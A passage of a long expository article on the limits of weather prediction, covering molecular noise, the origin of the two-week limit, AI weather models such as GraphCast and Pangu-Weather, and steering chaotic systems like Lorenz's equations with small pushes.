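These simulations used a *shell model*, which replaces the wind at every place with a single number for each size of eddy. Each size is half the one before and interacts only with the sizes closest to it. The simplification was necessary because the best simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach a Reynolds number of about 500, while the air near the ground has one of about 200 million. Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, ran a shell model at a Reynolds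 number of 10¹², with 1,024 runs from each of 256 starting states. The noise reached the largest eddies within one turnover. Noise added only at the start had the same effect as noise that continued throughout, so missing information about the molecules at a single instant would be enough to cause it.

Bandak and colleagues interpret their result as *spontaneous stochasticity*, which is randomness that remains even as the noise that triggers it shrinks towards nothing. A simpler case is a pair of dust particles in turbulent air. If r is the distance between them, Kolmogorov's rule says that they separate at a speed proportional to r^(1/3). In suitable units,

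dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If the particles start at the same point, the equation has one solution in which they stay together for ever, with r = 0, and another in which they drift apart, with r = (2t/3)^(3/2). The slightest disturbance is enough to separate them. In ordinary chaos, shrinking the noise to nothing leaves one possible future, but here many remain, and their probabilities do not depend on how weak the noise was.

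In real air, viscosity smooths the motion below half a millimetre. The equation fails at those scales, so the mathematics is exact only in the limit of an infinite Reynolds number. Eyink and Goldenfeld stress that the effect should still appear at large finite Reynolds numbers, provided the noise does not shrink too fast as the Reynolds number rises. Thermal noise easily meets this condition.

The evidence for spontaneous randomness is much stronger for simplified systems than for the atmosphere. Mathematicians have proved that particle paths become spontaneously random in an idealised model of turbulence, and that whole flows do so in some toy models. Simulations of realistic fluid equations show the same effect when two layers of fluid slide past each other or a heavy layer sits on a light one, but only if the boundary starts infinitely sharp. Laboratory experiments have tried to track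 particles that start close together, but Eyink and Goldenfeld report that the results remain inconclusive. The claim that molecular noise randomises large eddies in a few turnovers is based on shell models and a similar simplification, and Bandak and colleagues say that researchers still need to confirm it for real fluids.

If this limit is confirmed, better weather instruments could not overcome it. Laplace's intelligence would escape it by knowing where every molecule is, but a single cubic metre of air at ground level contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. The probabilities of different outcomes would still be predictable, and ensemble forecasts already try to estimate them.

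Molecular noise also bears on whether an actual butterfly could cause a storm. Valadão and colleagues added a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies to a shell model of turbulence. Viscosity shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow. A disturbance that small could become indistinguishable from the random motion of molecules, which would have changed the weather anyway.

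### Where the two-week figure comes from

The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. The AI hindcasts (forecasts of periods already past) in the 2026 paper stayed skilful for over a month.

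At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, so the estimate applies when the starting error is about a seventh that of a random guess. At the same rate, halving the starting error would extend the forecast to 19 days. Charney's number is an estimate of what observations of a certain quality can achieve, and it became an absolute limit only when people combined it with Lorenz's later argument.

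In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) and related papers, Shen and colleagues argue that Lorenz's 1969 model cannot establish the two-week limit either. The model leaves out friction and the baroclinic processes through which storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. According to Vonich and Hakim, Lorenz later acknowledged this criticism.

The objection is right about the number of days. The three largest eddy sizes contribute three-quarters of the sum, so a model that misrepresents large weather systems will get the sum wrong. Extending Kolmogorov's rule from 1,000 km to 10,000 km, where it does not hold, would raise the answer from 2.7 days to 12.5. But whether a limit exists depends on the small eddies, which the missing storm processes do not affect.

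More recent estimates come from *twin experiments*. A researcher runs the same model twice from almost identical states, treats one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measures how long they take to lose all resemblance. This shows how far ahead forecasts could reach if the model were perfect and the observations nearly so. Judt, in 2018 and 2020, used a global model fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, and Selz, in 2019, used one that represented them with a partly random scheme. Vonich and Hakim summarise these studies as giving a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

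These models include the storm processes that Lorenz's lacked, so they are better evidence for the number. They may still overestimate it somewhat, because even the finest of them leaves out most of the small eddies. When Freitas and colleagues removed the small eddies from their shell model without adding anything random in their place, errors took much longer to spread. Replacing the missing eddies with random noise largely restored the correct speed. Selz's random scheme does something similar for thunderstorms, so it is reassuring that the estimates roughly agree.

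### What better data can still buy

Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are now useful for about ten days. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend this to about 15. Ordinary exponential growth of errors could produce the same gain, so the estimate alone doesn't show that the strong butterfly effect is at work. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors double every 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models, much as they do in conventional ones, and at that rate a tenfold improvement adds about five days. A second tenfold improvement should distinguish the two explanations. At a fixed doubling time, it would extend the forecast to 20 days, but the twin experiments suggest that the two runs would already have nothing in common by day 17.

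Forecasters therefore have perhaps another week to gain, and it matters which errors they reduce. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) concludes that models with a grid of 1 km or finer would add very little, because small-scale errors reach full size quickly. The exception is a forecast for the next hour or two, where a storm warning could justify the cost. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that these large-scale errors often spoil regional forecasts before errors from the smallest eddies have had time to spread to larger scales. A small error in measuring a continent-sized weather system can matter more than failing to observe a thousand gusts, and it is much easier to correct.

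Some features of the weather stay predictable for longer because they change slowly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gives as examples El Niño, sea ice, soil moisture and a band of tropical storms that circles the globe over a month or two. Buizza and Leutbecher, who work there, found in 2015 that ensemble forecasts kept some skill for up to about 23 days. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the skill beyond two weeks to averaging over time and to these slow influences. For instance, a warm patch of ocean can make a wet month more likely.

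## AI weather models: skilful hindcasts past 30 days

The usual estimates that weather can be forecast at most two to three weeks ahead come from theory and from models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. A newer kind of model learns from records of past weather instead. Vonich and Hakim used one to follow the real atmosphere for about a month. But they chose each starting state using records of the weather that followed it, so researchers disagree about what the result means for forecasting.

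### Learning from forty years of weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of motion and heat to each, in steps of seconds or minutes. A learned model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers give it pairs of global weather maps, typically 6 to 24 hours apart, and adjust the weights until the network turns each earlier map into something close to the later one. To forecast ten days ahead, a computer uses each output as the next input.

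The maps usually come from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. It provides about 40 years of training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that a network learns a smooth rule for how weather changes and can apply what happened in one region to a similar situation in another, so it doesn't need a close match for today's weather. One earlier estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years because it assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and copy what came next.

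Learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many standard measures in forecasts of up to two weeks, using a small fraction of the computing power. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, report that learned models are also competitive for forecasts about a month ahead, which aim to estimate probabilities. Physics-based models can still do better on record-breaking extremes, which the training data don't contain. Learned models also depend on physics-based ones for their training data and, in most cases, for their starting states.

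### Working backwards to a better start

Because a neural network consists of simple arithmetic, a computer can work backwards through it and calculate how the forecast error would change if any number in the starting state were slightly different. *Gradient descent* uses this to improve the starting state a little at a time:

new state = old state − η × (slope of the error)

where η sets the size of each step. Vonich and Hakim applied this to GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, in a version with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km. For each start time, they followed four steps.

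1. Start from the ERA5 state and run GraphCast forward for two days.
2. Compare the run with what actually happened, according to ERA5, at every six-hour step.
3. Use the slope of the error to correct the starting state, and repeat this up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the run by three days and continue from the corrected state, until the run covers 14 days.

They lengthened the run gradually because a search over many days at once can easily get stuck.

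Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two a day throughout 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. At ten days, the corrected forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than forecasts from the unchanged ERA5 states, which means the typical error shrank by a little over 60%. In the worst case, squared error fell by 77%.

For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days. They judged these runs by the *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted departures from normal weather with the real ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a useless one, and forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. For the large highs and lows about five and a half kilometres up, where the air pressure is 500 hectopascals, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33.

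They also ruled out two simple explanations for the gain. Learned models often blur their forecasts, which lowers the squared error without adding information, but the corrected forecasts of most variables stayed about as varied as the real weather. The gain was at least as large in twelve cases that used a different reanalysis, so it didn't depend on testing GraphCast against the one it was trained on.

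However, the corrected states were much less useful in another model. When Vonich and Hakim fed all 732 to Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather starts from the weather at one moment and GraphCast from two, so Pangu-Weather received only half of each correction. But Vonich and Hakim also conclude that some of the corrections compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes, since an error in the starting state can cancel one that the model makes later.

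### Choosing the start after the finish

Vonich and Hakim showed that GraphCast can follow the real large-scale weather for about four weeks from starting states that differ from ERA5 by no more than the usual error in such estimates. They call this result an existence proof, meaning that it shows such states exist but not necessarily how to find them in practice. To find the right starting state for a forecast issued on 1 June, they would need to know the weather for the rest of June.

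Once the real broom has fallen, anyone can pick out a run from the ensemble forecast that ended on the same side, and its starting lean will be consistent with what people saw. That doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the fall. A chaotic weather model can likewise produce a vast number of different runs, and gradient descent is an efficient way to find one that matches the weather that occurred.

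However, the search could not have matched an arbitrary sequence of weather, because in the 32-day runs it adjusted about 11 million numbers to match about 690 million. GraphCast's large-scale behaviour must therefore resemble the atmosphere's. Vonich and Hakim also argue that the corrections make physical sense, because on average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

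The 14-day searches used no information about the weather after day 14, and the runs they corrected lost their advantage over ordinary forecasts near day 30, about 16 days later. That roughly matches the conventional limit. A forecaster on day 14 would have done better to start a new forecast, because by about day 15 a corrected run was as wrong as an ordinary forecast is five days after it starts.

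Even if the weather behaved exactly as GraphCast does, forecasting it for a month would require extraordinarily precise measurements. Vonich and Hakim started pairs of GraphCast runs from nearly identical states and found that the differences doubled about once a day. At a slower rate of one doubling every day and a half, extending a forecast from 10 days to 30 would still require a starting error about 10,000 times smaller. Because of this sensitivity, longer runs in their search needed such fine adjustments that they had to switch from arithmetic with about seven digits to arithmetic with about sixteen.

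### Adjusting the model instead

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. Changing as few as 1,536 numbers, equivalent to about 0.004% of the model's weights, reduced the error on the tenth day by 71%. Since adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting state, the success of either can't show whether the model or the starting state was wrong.

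To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it improved only GraphCast's, they discarded it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the resulting starting states alone reduced each model's error.

| Changes to the starting state that the search kept | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
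|---|---|---|
| Any that improved GraphCast's forecast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that improved both models' forecasts | 31% | 21% |

(These figures measure the typical error over ten days, not the squared error, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 21% on day four.)

The check narrowed the average gap between the models from 64 percentage points to 10. Restoring the changes to GraphCast's weights brought its improvement back up to 75%. Without the check, a long search could make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's were still improving. This is a typical sign of *overfitting*, or matching the peculiarities of one example instead of a general pattern.

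Two learned models may share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that a starting state is better. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) found evidence that AI models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that their 30-day result points to a longer limit on predictability, and they leave open where useful correction ends and overfitting begins.

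### Models without a butterfly effect

Researchers already had reason to distrust learned models on this question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started several Pangu-Weather forecasts from almost identical states and found that the differences grew only slowly. The forecasts lacked the strong butterfly effect, in which the smallest errors grow fastest. Their 2026 paper, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six learned models and compared them with ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany.

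The forecasts in each set differed at the start by a thousandth of the uncertainty in a normal forecast. In ICON, on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining, and then spread to larger scales. Selz and Craig also ran coarser versions of ICON with starting differences of various sizes. Reducing a large difference steadily extended the forecast, but below about a tenth of today's uncertainty, each further reduction added less time. With the tolerance Selz and Craig chose, the forecasts approached a limit of 12 to 13 days.

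Pangu-Weather and another learned model, Aurora, showed no sign of a limit, even with the smallest starting differences. GraphCast seemed to have a limit of about 15 days. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, seemed to have one of about 17 days. But these limits came from numerical noise, probably from rounding on the graphics processors that run such models. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast's limit rose to about 17 days and NeuralGCM's disappeared. None of the learned models reproduced the link between early error growth and rain.

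Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable for studying how tiny differences in starting conditions grow. They think the AI models' weakness probably comes from their training data. The error in a reanalysis is about a thousand times the initial differences between Selz and Craig's forecasts, so a network cannot learn from it how such small differences grow. This weakness hardly affects everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are still too large for the strong butterfly effect to be the main problem.

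Developers train some newer models to produce a realistic range of possible forecasts. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using 50 forecasts from each model for a single start date. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues report that the models struggled to reproduce how quickly these differences first grow at small scales.

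The evidence for that last finding is thin. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences already as large as they could get, so there was no growth to observe. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much difference as the physics-based ensemble, and its differences stayed smaller than the ensemble's. But 400 km is close to the finest detail that its grid can represent, so its result may be weak evidence about the other three.

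### Models that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a single explanation for the missing butterfly effect and the surprising accuracy of learned models. Part of their evidence comes from networks trained to run the weather backwards. A network that took in today's weather and produced yesterday's remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, while an identical network trained forwards was skilful for 9.1 days into the future.

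Running the weather backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and the flow of heat continually erase detail. A hot spot in a metal bar, for instance, spreads until the bar is evenly warm. Recovering the spot by running the equations backwards would require starting from temperature differences too small to measure, and any error in them would grow explosively. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran physical equations backwards, the calculations did blow up.

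They argue that the networks avoid this through *coarse-graining*, the loss of small or fast features from the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km, and a network that forecasts in 24-hour steps never receives data from the hours in between. It can learn how small features affect large ones on average without representing them individually, so the small features cannot magnify the network's errors. The network therefore simulates a smoother, slower atmosphere, which is easier to forecast and to run backwards.

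They tested the idea on a set of equations devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data of varying completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and could also run backwards, but it lacked the butterfly effect. When a network was trained on every variable at every time step, its errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, but it failed when run backwards and forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately.

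This is good evidence that the training data caused the difference, since the design of the networks stayed the same. It also suggests that errors in reanalyses are not the main cause, because these data came straight from the equations. But missing small features can't be the whole reason, because ICON, on an 80 km grid, has about as little fine detail as most of the learned models and still showed rapid early growth. ICON also uses time steps of no more than a few minutes and separate formulas for storms too small for its grid to represent.

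Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the time step mattered in Pangu-Weather too. The model has four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which forecasters normally combine to take as few steps as possible. Run alone, the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and differences of every size grew at the same slow rate. The one-hour network stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, and its smallest differences grew fastest, much as they do in ICON.

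Some of the lost accuracy may come simply from taking more steps, since every step can add a mistake. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the one-hour network. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the rapid growth of small differences, because networks trained only on Lorenz's slow variables mostly didn't show that growth, even at the shortest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect. The early growth of differences in its forecasts did not always coincide with rain, and it produced small-scale variation that is barely present in ERA5.

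### A longer limit or a missing process

In their original paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather systems, which could then be predictable for at least a month. If so, the slow growth of small errors in learned models might be realistic. Their best argument is that GraphCast was tracking the real atmosphere, which includes thunderstorms and gusts. If those had made large-scale weather unpredictable within two weeks, a model that does not simulate them should not have been able to track it for longer than that from any starting state.

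They can also point out that the evidence for the two-week limit comes from models, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Hassanzadeh and colleagues similarly argue that a learned model is not wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

The alternative is that thunderstorms do push large weather systems off course, and that the search built their effects into the starting state. Because the search used the weather that followed, it could select tiny changes that would grow into the right large-scale shifts weeks later. GraphCast is chaotic enough for this to work, and its lack of rapid small-scale error growth makes the runs easier to steer.

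The follow-up makes this alternative more likely. If the original corrections had mainly repaired errors in ERA5, they should have helped Pangu-Weather more than they did, and adjusting GraphCast's weights should not have worked as well as the corrections. The GraphCast hindcasts are therefore weak evidence that the limit is longer than two weeks, though the follow-up doesn't establish that the limit is two weeks.

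### A test without hindsight

The most direct test would be to find the best starting state using only observations made before the forecast begins, then compare the forecast with the weather over the following month. If such forecasts regularly kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 27 days, the conventional limit would be wrong. If they failed after two weeks, the cause might just be poor observations. Craig estimates that a forecast draws on four to five days of past data on average, because each new round of data assimilation dilutes the older information. Searching for a starting state that fits several weeks of past observations might extract more information, but it could also overfit.

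A simulated atmosphere would avoid that ambiguity. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based model. The networks lack PlaSim's butterfly effect. Researchers could measure PlaSim's predictability limit by running it repeatedly from nearly identical states, then use Vonich and Hakim's search to see how long one of the networks could follow PlaSim's weather. If the network kept up far beyond PlaSim's limit, the search would work even on weather that nobody could have forecast, and GraphCast's month-long hindcasts would be little evidence about the real atmosphere. If the network failed near PlaSim's limit, the case for a longer limit in the real atmosphere would be much stronger.

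Vonich and Hakim also propose trying their corrected states in physics-based models. If the improvement lasted beyond two weeks in a model with realistic thunderstorms, it would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of GraphCast. The result would matter for control as well as prediction, because anyone using a learned model to design a small push on a storm needs to know whether small disturbances grow as slowly in the atmosphere as they do in the model.

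## A simulated chaotic system: steering by small pushes

The growth of small differences spoils forecasts, but it can also make a system easier to control. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) argues that if a machine isn't chaotic, a small change to its settings alters its behaviour only slightly, so getting very different behaviour means rebuilding it. A chaotic machine contains an infinite number of different regular motions, and tiny adjustments can hold it in any one of them. The paper suggests building chaos into machines so that one machine could switch between several jobs.

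Their method gave some support to von Neumann's hope of controlling unstable processes, and it worked in the laboratory within a year. Researchers have since steered a simulation of Lorenz's three 1963 equations with pushes much smaller than the error in their measurements. It is less clear how much of this would apply to the atmosphere.

### Balancing on an unstable orbit

A *periodic orbit* is a path that returns to its starting state and then repeats. In a chaotic system these orbits are unstable, so a state slightly off the orbit moves away from it, much as a broom tips away from upright. The system never settles on any of them, but it passes close to each one from time to time. Ott and colleagues use this in five steps.

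1. Record one measurable quantity for long enough to identify some of the shorter periodic orbits. This doesn't require knowing the system's equations.
2. Choose the orbit on which the system performs best.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and how far the orbit moves when a setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
4. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to the chosen orbit.
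5. Change the setting by just enough to send the system back towards the orbit, and repeat the correction on every pass.

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, a long review of the field, illustrate the method with a single number x that changes at each step according to the rule

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When the setting r is 3.8, x jumps around chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. But if x is exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7368, it stays there, which makes this the simplest periodic orbit. Any small error grows 1.8-fold at each step. To cancel it, the controller changes r for one step by

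change in r = 9.3 × (x − 0.7368)

If x is too high by 0.001, the controller raises r by 0.0093, or about 0.25%, and the error shrinks to less than a hundredth of its size. Without the correction, x's motion would be chaotic again after about ten steps.

Keeping the corrections this small means a long wait before they can start. If r can change by no more than 0.01, the method works only when x is within about 0.001 of the orbit, and x might take a few hundred steps to come that close. Halving the largest permitted change doubles the average wait. Boccaletti and colleagues describe ways to shorten the wait by orders of magnitude, using small pushes to guide the system towards the orbit instead of waiting for it to arrive by chance.

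Small corrections also work only if random disturbances are small. A disturbance much larger than 0.001 would knock x out of the range where the controller can correct it, and the wait would begin again. When Ott and colleagues added noise to a similar simulation with two variables, the system stayed near its orbit most of the time but occasionally had bursts of chaos, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

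Later in 1990, William Ditto's group used the method on a real object, a magnetic metal ribbon 10 cm long and thinner than a sheet of paper. They clamped its lower end and placed it in a magnetic field, which changes the metal's stiffness. When part of the field rose and fell 0.85 times a second, the ribbon swayed chaotically. By slightly adjusting the steady part, the group made the ribbon repeat the same movement every cycle or every two cycles, and could switch between the two at will. Boccaletti and colleagues list later successes with lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart.

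### Staying on one wing of the butterfly

Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid are:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the strength of the circulation, and y and z describe horizontal and vertical temperature differences in the fluid. Researchers normally set σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, which makes the system chaotic. A plot of its path looks like a butterfly. The state circles on one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* compares the wings to two kinds of mid-latitude weather, one with steady westerly winds and one with those winds blocked.

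Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state on one wing. A run of the equations served as "nature". The controller received only noisy observations of its x, y and z, with a typical error of 1.4, every eight steps of 0.01 time units. The controller repeated the following cycle.

1. Combine the new observations with the previous forecast, using three slightly different estimates of the current state. The average estimate was wrong by about 0.32.
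2. Run a forecast from each estimate for up to four circuits of a wing, or about 300 steps.
3. If none of the three forecasts crosses to the other wing, do nothing until the next observations.
4. If at least one crosses, compare it with one that stays. The difference between them shows which direction separates a good outcome from a bad one.
5. Push nature along that direction at each of the next seven steps. Every push has the same size, D.

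When all three forecasts crossed, the controller used an earlier forecast that had stayed. Pushes in random directions didn't work.

For each setting, Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 experiments of 8,000 steps, or a little over 100 circuits. They counted an experiment as a success only if nature stayed on one wing throughout. Control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than 2.5 circuits, probably because a switch between wings takes about 2.3 circuits on average. With forecasts of four circuits, pushes of 0.03 succeeded in 39 of 40 experiments, but pushes of 0.02 in only two.

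In August 2026, Salles, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime*. They estimated the state in two other ways, with a different version of the ensemble Kalman filter, Miyoshi and Sun's method, and with a small neural network. The table shows the share of experiments that succeeded with four-circuit forecasts and pushes to all three variables.

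| Size of each push | Miyoshi and Sun | Salles and colleagues, Kalman filter | Salles, neural network | Salles, Kalman filter, observing every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.5% | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 92.5% | 100% | 0% |

The smallest push that works therefore depends heavily on how the controller estimates the state. Salles and colleagues also found that control was much less reliable when observations came every 25 steps. Miyoshi and Sun had found that this interval made little difference. Neither team explains the disagreement.

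Larger pushes can make control worse. Miyoshi and Sun tested this by using hindsight to leave out pushes that were unnecessary or that failed to prevent a switch. When pushes were larger than 0.2, leaving these out made control much more successful. When pushes were small, leaving out those that had seemed to fail made control less successful, which suggests that small pushes work by adding up over many cycles.

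A push of 0.05 is also larger than it sounds. The simulated system moved by about 0.58 in each step while under control, so the push was nearly 9% of that movement.

### Why one push must exceed the error

Suppose the controller's estimate of the current state is wrong by an amount e in the direction in which differences grow. It makes a single push of size p in the same direction and then waits for a time T. While both are still small, they grow at the same rate:

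shift in the outcome = p × exp(λT)

uncertainty in the outcome = e × exp(λT)

Dividing the shift by the uncertainty cancels the exponential and leaves p/e. A longer wait increases both by the same factor, so the push moves the outcome by more than the uncertainty only if p is greater than e.

For Lorenz's equations, λ is about 0.9 per time unit, so differences roughly double with every circuit and grow about 15-fold in four circuits. Over those four circuits, a single push of 0.05 would become a shift of about 0.8, while an error of 0.32 would become an uncertainty of about 5. If the errors follow a bell curve and the system would otherwise have an even chance of ending up on either side of a boundary, the push raises the chance of the desired side from 50% to only 56%. A push as large as the error would raise it to 84%, and one twice as large as the error to 98%.

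Better measurements help a controller far more than a forecaster. Making the estimate ten times more accurate extends a forecast by only a fixed amount of time, but it lets a controller get the same result with a push a tenth the size. With an error of 0.032, the push of 0.05 would have a 94% chance of success.

Repeated correction removes the need for a long forecast, as it did for the player with a magnet under the pinball table. Suppose a controller tries to keep nature on a chosen path and can push as hard as it needs to. Each correction removes the deviation that the controller can see and leaves one of about e, the error in its estimate. If the next correction comes after a time τ, the deviation grows in the meantime to

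e × exp(λτ)

With corrections every eight steps, an error of 0.32 grows on average to only 0.34 before the next correction. But correcting more often cannot reduce the deviation below e. If the controller must avoid a boundary closer than that, it needs a better estimate.

Miyoshi and Sun succeeded with pushes as small as a tenth of the error in the estimate, but they pushed many times. When they observed only x, the error rose to 0.91, yet pushes of 0.03 succeeded in all 40 experiments. The seven pushes in a cycle add up to 0.21 if they point in roughly the same direction, so five cycles can exceed the error, and a typical switch takes long enough for about 20. Each cycle also brings a new observation, which helps to correct earlier mistakes about where nature is.

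Miyoshi and Sun had also chosen an easy goal. Their controller only had to keep nature from crossing to the other wing, not make it follow an exact path. They report that the pushes moved nature towards more stable regions. The equations imply that a small deviation grows by only about 6% per circuit near the centre of a wing, whereas it doubles on the whole butterfly, so the controller has much less growth to counteract there. None of this fully explains why pushes of 0.03 nearly always worked and pushes of 0.02 nearly always failed.

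Because growth rates vary so much from place to place, the timing of a controller's pushes also matters. Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, used the same three equations but calculated at every step how fast a small difference would grow. When the rate passed a threshold, a computer searched for the weakest series of pushes that would keep the state within set bounds for the next ten steps. The state stayed on one wing for 2,000 steps, and the controller intervened in only 201 of them. Raising the threshold reduced the number of interventions but required stronger pushes and more energy overall.

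Liu and colleagues report that nearly every push used less than 0.03% of the system's energy. They define energy as the sum of the squares of the three variables, so 0.03% corresponds to a push of about 1.7% of the size of the state. When they started the system near the boundary between the wings, some early pushes used more than 0.5%, and at first the controller could not prevent switches while staying within its limits. Small pushes are therefore enough only if the controller acts early enough. The experiment included random noise but did not involve estimating the state from observations, so it cannot show how accurate that estimate would have to be.

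### Control as the mirror image of forecasting

A small push changes the weather substantially only after the forecast has become useless, so choosing the right push seems hard. Miyoshi (2026), in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, responds to this problem by treating control of a chaotic system as the mirror image of data assimilation. According to *Taming the Butterfly* (2026), an announcement from RIKEN, the Japanese institute where Miyoshi works, data assimilation uses observations to keep a model close to nature. Control uses pushes to keep nature close to a model run with a better outcome, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage.

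The two have the same mathematical form. *Data Assimilation* (2015), a textbook, describes an assimilation method as a controller that steers a model towards data:

next model state = forecast + K × (observation − model state)

where K sets the strength of the correction. Replacing the model with nature and the observation with the target gives

next state of nature = natural change + K × (target − state of nature)

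where "natural change" means the state that nature would reach by itself. In the simplest case, the gap between the two doubles at each step if nobody intervenes. With the correction, the new gap is (2 − K) times the old one. If K is 1.5, the gap halves at each step instead, whether the correction is changing a model or the world.

This connection is older than Miyoshi's paper. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman showed that, for linear systems, the best way to estimate a state and the best way to control it depend on the same equation. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) argues that, after six decades of work, the theory is still incomplete for nonlinear systems with noise. For chaotic systems, Yohei Sawada had pointed out in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) that modern data assimilation and a standard method of control minimise similar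 measures of error. This well-established resemblance lets researchers borrow forecasting methods for control, but a method that works for one may not work for the other.

Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, notes that pushing only z can control the whole Lorenz system, but observing only z is not enough to estimate it. One possible reason is that reversing the signs of x and y leaves Lorenz's equations unchanged. Because z therefore behaves identically on both wings, an observer who sees only z cannot tell which wing the state is on, while a controller that observes all three variables can.

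Miyoshi's more important contribution may be the advice to choose a target that is easier to follow than the natural path. This is roughly what happened in the 2022 experiment, when the pushes moved the simulated system to a calmer part of its wing. For the weather, someone would first have to find a calm, harmless target close enough to reach with the available pushes.

Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, points out that keeping a global model in step with the atmosphere requires large changes throughout the model. A computer can make them by overwriting numbers in its memory. If control is the mirror image of this process, keeping the whole atmosphere in step with a chosen model run would require changes on a similar scale to real air, which is impossible. Sawada concludes that people can hope only to influence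 the weather in a small region for a limited time, while errors flow in from outside.

### What three variables leave out

The state in the 2022 experiment had three numbers, while the starting states that Vonich and Hakim adjusted in GraphCast had about 11 million. Controlling the atmosphere would require more corrections as well as more computing. Small differences in Lorenz's equations grow in only one direction at any moment, so a controller can oppose them with one well-aimed push. In the atmosphere, they grow in many directions at once, in different places, and a controller would have to measure and correct every one that threatened its goal.

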